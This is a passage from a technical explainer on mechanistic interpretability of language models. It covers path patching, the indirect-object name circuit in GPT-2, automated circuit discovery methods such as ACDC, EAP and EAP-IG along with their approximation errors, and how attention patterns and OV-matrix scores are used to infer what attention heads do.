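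Path patching can distinguish between explanations that ordinary patching leaves open. Suppose that corrupting component A hurts the answer, and so does corrupting a later component, B. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these structures look identical when whole components are patched. Patching only the direct path from A to the output tells them apart, because it has an effect only in the second structure. So even if two nodes have high scores, a researcher has to test the path between them before concluding that they are connected.

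*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from one sender and receiver to any set of paths. The researcher lists the paths thought to matter and feeds a different prompt into all the others. If the list is complete, the output should stay the same.

Researchers have used patching to test a well-known account of induction, where a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In that account, one head marks each token with information about the token before it. A later head, called an induction head, then finds the token that followed the earlier "N" and copies it.

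In a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the behaviour. On this scale, 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads are irrelevant, and 100% requires the same loss as the original model on every example. A first refinement, which mainly added paths where first-layer heads process the token at their own position, raised the figure to 48.6%. So even if the heads in the usual account are correct, a diagram with only its arrows would omit connections that the model relies on.

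### Tracing the name circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find their circuit, starting at the output and looking for the heads that directly affected the logits. After finding the Name Mover heads, they looked for the heads that affected those, and continued back towards the input. At each step they patched in values from sentences with three unrelated names.

An attention head receives information through its queries, keys and values, so each step of the search also required choosing which of these to follow. For the Name Movers, the search followed the queries, because the values seemed to do little more than copy the input tokens, and the correct name comes so early in the sentence that its keys probably contain little information about the task. For the next group of heads, the values mattered most, although patching the keys revealed a few more heads.

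| Route from each candidate head | Heads found | Name and proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| To the logits | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name Movers, which copy the name they attend to |
| To the logits | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to |
| To the queries of the Name Movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-Inhibition Heads, which reduce attention to the repeated name |
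| To the values or keys of the S-Inhibition Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Duplicate Token Heads, which attend to a name's earlier occurrence |
| To the values or keys of the S-Inhibition Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Induction Heads, which attend to the token after that occurrence |
| To the keys of the Induction Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous Token Heads, which pass information about each token to the next position |
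| To the logits, after ablation of the Name Movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Backup Name Movers, which copy names when the usual heads are missing |

These seven classes contain 26 heads. Most are active at only one or a few positions, and the circuit makes up 1.1% of the model's head-position combinations. The "S" in S-Inhibition stands for the subject, the person who gives the drink.

Wang and colleagues found most of the heads by path patching, but they often relied on other evidence to group them into classes. The same patching experiments turned up both Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads, which they separated by where the heads attend. They describe three of these heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) as fuzzy members of their classes because their attention patterns were less clear. The eight Backup Name Movers were the heads outside the other groups whose effect after the ablation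 exceeded a 2% cutoff.

Zhang and Nanda checked how much of this circuit ordinary activation patching would find, and the result depended on how they corrupted the prompt. When they replaced the repeated name and measured the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads but only one of the three Name Movers, the heads that produce the answer. When they instead changed the two names in the opening clause, almost all the techniques they tried detected all three Name Movers. Every head they list as detected was already in the circuit from Wang's team, which supports the original result.

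Wang and colleagues also didn't trace the role of the MLPs in their original search. The model still performed well after ablating any single MLP beyond the first layer, but it couldn't do the task after ablating all of them together. This resembles the OR circuit, where breaking one component at a time makes each look unnecessary.

### Known connections, unknown computations

Path patching showed that the S-Inhibition Heads affect the answer through the queries of the Name Movers, but not what information they send. The heads could send the name "John", so that the Name Movers avoid that name wherever it occurs, or the position of the first "John", so that the Name Movers avoid that position whatever name is there. Patching the path would lower the logit difference in either case, so Wang and colleagues needed further experiments with specially altered sentences to separate the two. They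 found that the heads send both.

Wang and colleagues still couldn't explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do, or how the model uses its Induction Heads in this task. In other tasks, an induction head predicts the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the example, the token after the first "John" is "went", which doesn't help the model choose between "Mary" and "John". The S-Inhibition Heads seem to use the output of the Induction Heads as a sign of where the first "John" was, but Wang and colleagues did not investigate how.

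## How is the search for connections automated, and how reliable is it?

Wang and colleagues traced the name circuit by hand, deciding after each round of path patching which heads to follow next. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) replaces those decisions with a fixed rule for removing edges.

To judge a subgraph, Conmy and colleagues compare its predictions with the full model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

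$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) = \sum_t p_G(t)\,\ln\frac{p_G(t)}{p_H(t)}$$

Here $p_G(t)$ is the probability that the full model $G$ gives to token $t$, and $p_H(t)$ is the probability when every edge outside the subgraph $H$ carries its value from the corrupted prompt. The divergence is 0 if the two agree on every token and positive otherwise. Unlike the logit difference, it doesn't require a choice of right and wrong tokens. The algorithm averages it over the prompts and works as follows:

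1. Start with $H = G$, the graph with all its edges.
2. Go through the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, try the incoming edges one by one, beginning with those from the latest layers. Remove an edge on trial by giving it its corrupted value.
4. Measure how much the divergence rises. If the rise is smaller than a threshold $\tau$, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
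5. After the last node, return the edges that remain.

Suppose the divergence is 0.10 before a trial and 0.13 after it, with $\tau = 0.05$. The increase of 0.03 is below the threshold, so the algorithm removes the edge, and the next trial starts from 0.13. Small increases can therefore add up over thousands of removals, even though each is below the threshold.

The order in which ACDC tests edges also affects its result, because it tests each edge in a graph that has already lost others. In an OR circuit, where either of two inputs is enough, ACDC removes the input it tests first and then keeps the other, as Conmy and colleagues confirmed in a toy transformer. Testing each input with the other intact would find neither, so ACDC does somewhat better, but its choice between them is arbitrary.

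### What ACDC recovered

ACDC's best-known result is the 68-edge circuit for the year task ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), chosen from about 32,000 edges. ACDC "rediscovered" all five component types in the manual circuit, but each type is a group, such as the late MLPs, and finding a type doesn't require finding every member or edge. The manual circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues implemented it, and ACDC returned only about a quarter of them.

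The run used the difference in probability between valid and invalid years instead of the KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues summarise performance over the full range of thresholds by the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. An area of 1 means that the method perfectly separates the manual circuit's edges from the rest, and 0.5 corresponds to guessing. On the year task, ACDC scored 0.853 with the KL divergence but 0.461 with the probability difference. The 68-edge circuit is thus a favourable example from a setting that usually worked poorly.

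On the name task, ACDC used the KL divergence and 50 prompts from a single template, and found nine heads, all in the 26-head circuit from Wang's team. It missed the Negative Name Movers. A much lower threshold recovered them, but the circuit then had 443 edges and included heads that the manual study had not found. With the logit difference, no threshold recovered the negative heads, because they lower the score and removing them looks like an improvement.

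Circuits found by hand may be wrong, so Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose true circuits are certain because they were compiled from known programs, one of which reverses a list. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. When it used corrupted activations with the same measure of error, it scored 0.679 on one and 0.200 on the other. Researchers normally have good reason to prefer corrupted activations to zeros, but they don't work better for every model.

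### Estimating every edge at once

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the number of runs exact patching needs is proportional to the number of prompts times the number of components. For 1,000 prompts and the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, that is 156,000 runs. The model has about 200 times as many edges as components, so patching each edge would take proportionally more runs.

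*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids a separate run for each edge by estimating the effect of every edge from a gradient. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), extends an approximation that Neel Nanda proposed for patching in general.

Consider an edge from node $u$ to node $v$. It carries $z_u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ on the corrupted one, and $M$ is the measure of performance. If $M$ were a straight-line function of the value on the edge, its change would be the change in that value times the slope. The first-order Taylor approximation treats $M$ as if this were true:

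$$M(\text{edge} = z'_u) - M(\text{edge} = z_u) \;\approx\; (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_{v} M$$

The term $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the input of $v$. It can replace the gradient with respect to the edge because the input of $v$ is a sum, and a small change in any term changes the total by the same amount. One backward pass through the model, the calculation normally used in training, gives this gradient for every node. Two forward passes give the activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. Each edge then needs only one multiplication of vectors.

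EAP then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps as many as the researcher wants. On two of three tasks, it matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did, which is odd because EAP only approximates the experiment that ACDC performs.

Syed and colleagues tested how accurately EAP approximates patching in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Agreement with a manual circuit is evidently a poor test of how well a method approximates patching. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, a combination that outperformed EAP alone on this task.

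### When the gradient misleads

A gradient describes only what happens near the current activation. Suppose the measure depends on a single number $z$ through the function $f(z) = \min(z, 1)$, which rises until $z$ reaches 1 and is flat from then on. Let $z$ be 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Real patching lowers the measure from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates

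$$(0 - 3) \times 0 = 0$$

and misses the edge completely. The opposite error occurs if the clean value lies on the slope. With a clean value of 0.5 and a corrupted value of 5, EAP predicts a rise of 4.5, while the true rise is 0.5.

The same problem rules out the KL divergence as a measure for EAP. On the clean prompt, the unmodified model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

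EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, blend the token embeddings of the corrupted prompt, $x'$, with those of the clean prompt, $x$, and compute

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{v} M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

With $m = 5$ and $z$ moving evenly from 0 to 3, the method would take slopes at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. These slopes are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.2, so the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The method now detects the edge, and more steps would bring the estimate closer to −1. But in a real model, an internal activation may not move evenly when the embeddings do, so more steps don't guarantee that the estimate for each edge will match the exact patching effect.

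On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from EAP. Circuits based on real patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit could share many nodes with a reference circuit without being faithful, so they recommend measuring faithfulness directly. Selecting among the scored edges with a greedy search produced more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring ones.

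Relevance patching (*RelP*, 2025) also changes the gradient term, replacing it with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that uses local rules to distribute a model's output back through the network. It still multiplies these coefficients by the difference in activations. Li and Subramani explain that the rules conserve the total attribution from one layer to the next.

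One simple rule of this type treats a non-linear function as multiplication by the ratio of its output to its input. In the example, that ratio is 1/3 at the clean value, and multiplying it by the input change of −3 gives the correct output change of −1. If the corrupted value were 2 instead of 0, however, the rule would give −1/3, although the true change would be 0 because the function is flat between the two values. Relevance patching thus replaces one approximation with another, which may be better or worse for a particular component.

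### Learning which edges to keep

A different approach is to train a mask. Each edge or component gets a number $g$ between 0 and 1 and passes on $g$ times its clean value plus $1-g$ times its corrupted value. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the model's output while keeping as few edges or components as possible. At the end, the researcher rounds each number to 0 or 1.

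Conmy and colleagues adapted one such method, Subnetwork Probing, and applied the mask to components rather than edges. Training the whole mask together can account for interactions that separate scores ignore, but it doesn't always do so. In the toy OR circuit, the mask, too, kept only one of the two inputs.

Flexible training can also find circuits that don't exist. As a control, Conmy and colleagues shuffled some of a small model's weights so that it could no longer continue repeated patterns, then searched it for a circuit that matched the original model's output. There should have been little to find, but mask training could still improve the match, especially when it replaced activations with zeros. They conclude that mask training is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding false circuits.

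The methods differ greatly in how many model runs they need. For one batch of prompts in GPT-2 small, the approximate numbers are:

| Method | Model runs | Does the number grow with the number of edges? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge separately | About 32,000 forward passes | Yes |
| ACDC | Up to about 32,000 forward passes | Yes |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | No |
| EAP-IG with five steps | About five times the gradient calculations of EAP | No |
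| Relevance patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | No |
| Learned masks | One forward and one backward pass per training step, often for hundreds of steps or more | No, though training may take longer |

ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of tests grows roughly as the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues overstate the computation required when they describe it as exponential in the number of nodes. Running time also depends on the settings. A run on the name task with a single input per head took 8 minutes on one A100, a graphics processor for data centres, while runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges in the finer graph sometimes took several hours.

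### Comparing the search methods

Since each study tends to use its own prompts and scores, Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on fixed datasets. It has two tracks. The first, circuit localization, tests whether a method can find the parts of a model that perform a task, and scores the result by faithfulness. Only this track tests the search methods described here. The second, causal variable localization, tests whether a method can find where the model's activations hold a particular intermediate quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition. This is closer to evidence of function because it concerns what an activation holds.

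Finding good circuits and accurately scoring single components are different goals. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested GIM, a gradient method aimed at faithfulness measures like those in MIB. On 12 of 13 tasks, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single heads. It may still be a good way to find circuits, but its scores are not a substitute for the results of patching experiments.

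Results on a shared benchmark also depend on how one ablates the rest of the model. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. A method that ranks first on MIB may therefore not rank first under a different ablation.

An automated search can give a disappointing result because its scores approximate patching badly, because the circuit depends too much on the prompts, or because the circuit is faithful but unexplained. Better search can largely fix the bad approximation. It can also show which parts of a circuit depend on the prompts, but it can't determine which prompts define the behaviour or explain the circuit.

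### Errors in the approximation

Zhang and Wang studied attribution patching for single components, where a researcher can still check the estimates against real patching. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the true effect is

$$\nabla M^{\top}\delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}(\nabla^2 M)\,\delta \;+\; \text{a smaller remainder}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term, $\nabla M^{\top}\delta$. The next term involves the Hessian $\nabla^2 M$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature, or how the slope changes. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature comes mainly from the network after the patched component. In three families of models, it was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own non-linear function and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the scores with the component's own curvature made them much worse.

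Calculating the missing term takes one extra backward pass per component. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
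| GPT-2, name task | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name task | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

The correction nearly removes the error on the name task in two of the models. In Pythia-410M, the change in activations is so large that one step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, even five steps leave an error of almost half the range, so the methods that use little compute remain unreliable there.

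Flat regions are also a problem for the one-step correction. In the example with $f(z) = \min(z, 1)$, the first and second derivatives are both zero at the clean value, so only a method that uses intermediate points can detect the effect.

Errors of this size can change which components are included in a circuit. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, while Wang's team had classed it as a Previous Token Head. Ranking heads by effect cannot settle this disagreement about its function.

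To save computation, Zhang and Wang correct only the components whose missing term is large relative to their original score. In Pythia-410M, their recommended cutoff flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

Approximation errors probably also explain part of the disagreement between methods. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and relevance patching on the same prompts, so the dataset could not be the cause. The two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, and their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap (shared components divided by all components in either circuit) of 0.23. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

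Part of this pattern comes from the MLPs. In two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits. A method that nearly always selects MLPs will produce similar circuits for any task. The overlap here is so low that a single method's diagram deserves little trust until real patching confirms it, although different circuits may still implement the same mechanism.

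### Dependence on the prompts

Even perfect patching scores would describe only the prompts in the experiment. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet treated circuit discovery as statistical estimation, in which a researcher should check how much the result varies between samples. They found that EAP-IG circuits changed markedly even when the prompts were merely paraphrased, according to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026).

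Seth and colleagues, whose company publishes the toolkit they describe, call circuits from EAP and its variants highly stable when they resample the data. The two findings are compatible because samples from one template share the same wording and word order, so a circuit can be stable across them even if it depends on that wording and order. Paraphrases are a harder test, and a more relevant one for anyone who wants to generalise beyond a template.

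Anani and colleagues try to keep only the parts of a circuit that don't depend on a few particular examples. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with a fixed probability, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this many times and record how often each edge or component enters the circuit.
3. Include it if the share exceeds a threshold $\tau$, exclude it if it was left out equally consistently, and otherwise make no decision.

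The procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. With high confidence, these decisions stay the same after any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting a prompt. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, $r$ is 5. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.5$ it is 0, so a useful guarantee requires each search to work with a small fraction of the data.

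On GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the search method, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges at the same or better accuracy. However, the guarantee is narrow: in the example, it covers five changed prompts whether the dataset contains 100 or 10,000, so it doesn't cover paraphrasing the whole dataset. It also applies to stability, not correctness, so if the search makes the same mistake on nearly every sample, that mistake is certified too.

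*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Spectral Circuit Analysis, which uses paraphrases in its search and needs no corrupted prompts. The method calculates how the loss on each prompt would respond to small changes in the model's weights, then averages these gradients over several paraphrases, which tends to cancel out effects specific to one wording. For each layer's attention heads, and separately for its MLP, a singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. A component scores highly if the gradients in its part of the layer consistently point in similar directions and it contributes strongly to the main directions.

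Zhang and colleagues report that their method performed about as well as or better than EAP and its variants on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On the name task, the ten heads it ranked highest all belonged to the known circuit. The method is promising for cases where no good corrupted prompt exists, but it only ranks heads and MLP matrices and doesn't identify the edges between them. Both models are also very small, so the results don't show that the method works on larger models, where automation is most needed.

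Researchers can use more samples and paraphrases to separate stable components from accidental ones, but this doesn't settle how varied the prompts should be. If a model uses different components for two phrasings of the same question, a circuit that changes with the wording is accurate, and forcing it to be stable would hide the difference.

### Faithful circuits without an explanation

Even if a search used exact patching scores and returned the same edges for every reasonable set of prompts, it would give the researcher only a list of edges, as in the year task.

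Conmy and colleagues describe a study in which Mathwin and colleagues applied ACDC to prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small continues with "he". They used separate nodes for the important words. The resulting circuit ran from the name to the word "is" and from there to the end of the sentence, and the MLP in layer 7 at "is" had more incoming edges than any other node. This route was surprising and would have been hard to guess. To interpret it, the researchers used attention patterns to confirm that heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend to the name and heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is". The edges alone don't show what the MLP does with the information it receives.

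A circuit can fail to show that one component has two functions. In the Python documentation task, an earlier manual study had found that head 1.4 does different jobs at different positions in the text. ACDC recovered the head as a single node because Conmy and colleagues had not divided the graph by position. They acknowledge that nobody could infer the two functions from ACDC's output at any level of detail they studied. A graph divided by position could have shown the head as two nodes with different connections, but a researcher would still have had to work out what each one does.

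## What do attention patterns and head weights show about a head's function?

Patching can place a head in a circuit without revealing what the head does there. To find that out, researchers usually look at where the head reads, which its attention pattern shows, and at what it writes through its OV matrix. For a whole text, with one row of $X$ for each position, the pattern is

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_{QK} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \text{mask}\right)$$

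The mask is 0 where a position may read from another and −∞ where the other comes later in the text. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of 0, so no position can read ahead. Each row of $A$ belongs to one reading position. Here is an invented pattern for the text "Ann left. Ann":

| Position that reads | Ann | left | . | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
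| . | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ann | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The first row is the same for every head because the first token can attend only to itself. In the other three rows, each token attends mostly to the one before it: "left" to "Ann", the full stop to "left", and the second "Ann" to the full stop. This suggests a previous-token head. A duplicate-token head would put most of the last row's weight on the first "Ann", the earlier copy of the same token. An induction head would put it on "left", the token after that copy.

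A head's attention pattern on one text can suggest a role by accident, so researchers vary the text. Lan and colleagues used prompts in which the months were in order but the numbers were not. In head 1.5 of GPT-2 small, months attended to months and numbers to numbers. In head 4.4, only the months attended to each other. Head 1.5 therefore seems to respond to tokens of the same kind, and head 4.4 to tokens that are also in sequence. Lan and colleagues could not tell the role of head 16.0 in Llama-2-7B from its pattern, although it was one of the three most important heads for this task.

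The classes are also less firm than their names imply, because some heads are borderline. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) rescored the heads of GPT-2 small for these three roles. Head 0.10 dropped out of the duplicate-token class, and heads 5.8 and 5.9 dropped out of the induction class. Wang's team had already described all three as fuzzy members. Head 4.11 remained a previous-token head, which counts against the duplicate-token label that Zhang and Wang gave it.

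Even a clear attention pattern doesn't show what a head writes. The Name Movers and Negative Name Movers both attend to names but have opposite effects on the names' scores. A researcher who saw only the patterns would give all five heads the same label.

### Weighting the pattern by what the head reads

A value-weighted pattern takes account of the size of the vectors that the attention weights multiply. It replaces each weight $A_{ij}$ with

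$$A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert$$

where $v_j$ is the head's value vector at position $j$. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a token with a value vector of length 1, and 0.1 to a token with one of length 20. The products are 0.9 and 2, so the second token contributes more despite its small weight.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used such patterns on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, far larger than the models in most earlier circuit studies. They gave it multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D and looked for the components that directly raised the score of the correct letter. Thirty-two heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. The value-weighted patterns divided the heads into four groups, though without sharp boundaries:

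- Correct letter heads read from the label of the correct answer.
- Uniform heads read about equally from all four labels.
- Single letter heads read mostly from one fixed label, whichever answer is correct.
- Amplification heads read from the last few tokens and may strengthen information that is already there.

The patterns also show that these heads read from the labels, not the answer texts. This helped to rule out the explanation that the model copies each label to the text of its answer and then reads the letter from the text of the correct one. Each label comes before its own answer, so its position cannot contain information about that answer's text. The heads therefore probably use the labels only to look up the letter of an answer the model has already chosen. Patching supported this account by identifying an earlier head that reads the text of the correct answer and affects the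 queries of the correct letter heads.

Lieberum and colleagues then tested how well the name "correct letter head" describes the heads when the prompt format changes. They reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, which did not hurt performance on ordinary questions, and then varied the prompts. New separators between the answers made no significant difference. With random capital letters as labels, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and the model did the task badly. The name therefore fits the heads well for the labels A to D but only partly for other labels, which the original attention patterns could not have shown.

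Value weighting still leaves out the vector's direction. A long vector may raise the correct letter's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The length is also measured before the head's output matrix is applied, and that matrix can shrink some vectors much more than others.

### Patterns as maps between positions

Each weight in an attention pattern links two positions, so the pattern is also a map of connections, though between tokens rather than the components in a circuit diagram. Attention knockout tests this map causally. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced it, arguing that only attention moves information between positions in the model, so blocking attention between two positions should show whether anything important passes between them.

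The researcher sets the mask for the chosen pair of positions to −∞. The softmax then distributes the blocked weight over the remaining positions. If a row of attention weights was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the researcher blocks the first position, the other two weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The head loses one source and reads more from the others, and either change could affect the model's answer.

For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", the method can test in which layers the last position receives information from the subject ("The Eiffel Tower") and about the relation (location). *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations* found that the important information from the non-subject words reached the last position in earlier layers than the important information from the subject, even when the subject and the relation swapped places in the sentence.

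Researchers often block several layers at once, because information that cannot pass in one layer may pass in the next. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) blocked the last two layers for this reason. *Map the Flow* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about videos, measures the effect of blocking as the relative change in the probability of the original answer, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 counts as −75%.

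Recent studies add controls because blocking any attention may disturb the model. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) tests whether a model reads an option's name, its description or the other options by blocking one kind of link at a time in windows of four layers. Comparing different links in the same layers helps separate the loss of particular information from general damage. These knockouts apply to every head in the window, so they can't identify which head carried the information. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks links only in chosen heads, first from a cultural identity to an associated item, then from an unrelated identity to the same item. If the heads specifically connect the associated pair, only the first knockout should weaken the model's preference.

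A knockout can confirm that the answer depends on attention to certain tokens in certain layers, but it doesn't show what information the model gets from them.

### Scoring what a head would write

For the content of a head's output, researchers turn to its OV matrix. The usual procedure, which Wang and colleagues used for names and Lan and colleagues adapted for sequences, is:

1. Run the model on a token $s$ and take the residual stream at its position after the first MLP. Call this vector $x_s$.
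2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, which gives what the head would write if it attended only to this position.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and the unembedding to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Check whether the expected token $t$ is among the five highest.
5. Repeat for a list $D$ of pairs $(s,t)$ and report the share that pass.

As a formula, with $\text{LN}$ for layer normalisation and $W_U$ for the unembedding, the score is

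$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \in \text{top}_5\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(W_{OV}\,x_s)\big)\big]$$

For the copy score, the expected token is the input itself, so "Mary" should give "Mary". For the successor score, it is the next member of the sequence, so "3" should give "4". One token can pass both tests, as many numbers do for head 9.1. Reversing the sign of the OV matrix tests for suppression. The Negative Name Movers had a copy score of 98% after this reversal, compared with 12% for an average head. This is a reason to give them a separate label, which their attention patterns could not provide.

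Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) give a second definition of "successor score" in *Successor Heads*. When the input is "Monday", a head must score "Tuesday" higher than every other day, but the rank of "Tuesday" in the whole vocabulary doesn't matter. A head counts as a successor head if it passes this test for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. They found such heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

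The two definitions can disagree, so a successor score means little without its definition. If the head ranks "Monday" first and "Tuesday" second for the input "Monday", it passes the top-five test but fails the test of Gould and colleagues. If it ranks "Tuesday" 300th and all the other days lower, it fails the top-five test but passes the other.

Both versions assume that the head attends fully to the token being tested. In practice, it may attend to other tokens, so an ability encoded in its weights may appear on only some prompts. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) found that head 8.11 of GPT-2 small had a weight-based score of 0.88 for copying names. When they measured the head's actual output on prompts of the form "This is a document about" plus a name, the score was only 0.23. It rose to 0.92 when the prompt demonstrated copying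 with pairs like "John->John".

The early state $x_s$ is another simplification. A head in layer 9 reads a stream to which nine earlier layers have added information. Apart from layer normalisation, the OV matrix treats those additions separately, since

$$W_{OV}(x_s + \Delta) = W_{OV}\,x_s + W_{OV}\,\Delta$$

and the score covers only the first term. For the S-Inhibition Heads, the second term is essential. They read at the second "John", where earlier heads have added the information that the name is a repeat. A test that gave them only the early state for "John" would leave out the signal they pass on.

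Step 3 also skips all the later layers, so, like direct logit attribution, the score misses the function of heads that mainly influence other heads. A low score can therefore mean that the head does something that can't be described in terms of output tokens.

### Reading every head from its weights

Copy and successor scores each test for one operation that a researcher already has in mind. Elhelo and Geva extended the idea to many operations and to every head in a model, in a framework called MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS). For each head it uses the matrix

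$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

where $E$ holds the token embeddings, $U$ is the unembedding, and $W_{VO}$ is the OV matrix written for vectors that are rows. $M$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "France" lists how strongly the head would promote each token after reading "France". In most of the models, Elhelo and Geva first passed the embeddings through the first MLP, as in the earlier scores. In Llama-3.1-70B they got better results without it.

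MAPS can search for a known relation, such as country to capital. A head's score is the share of pairs, like France and Paris, in which the second token is among the top $k$ entries in the first token's row. Elhelo and Geva set $k$ to 10 for most relations, or 25 in the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary, and counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. This threshold is low, so they also scored random matrices with similar statistics. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 random matrices reached the threshold for at least one relation, compared with 250 real heads. In the other five models, no random matrix did.

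They tested 20 relations and compared the scores with what the heads wrote on real prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, most correlations were between 0.71 and 0.95 when each head could attend only to the word in question. With normal attention, many stayed close to that, but the correlation for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. In a further experiment, they removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation and measured the model's accuracy on questions that needed it:

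| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing these heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-12B, copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

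The scores clearly pick out heads that matter in the first case, where accuracy on other relations hardly changed. However, the experiment removed 75 heads from Pythia-12B, and only 31 had passed the 15% threshold for country to capital, so it supports the ranking better than the label of any single head. The last row is a reason for caution, because a model may have many heads that could perform an operation and still work without them.

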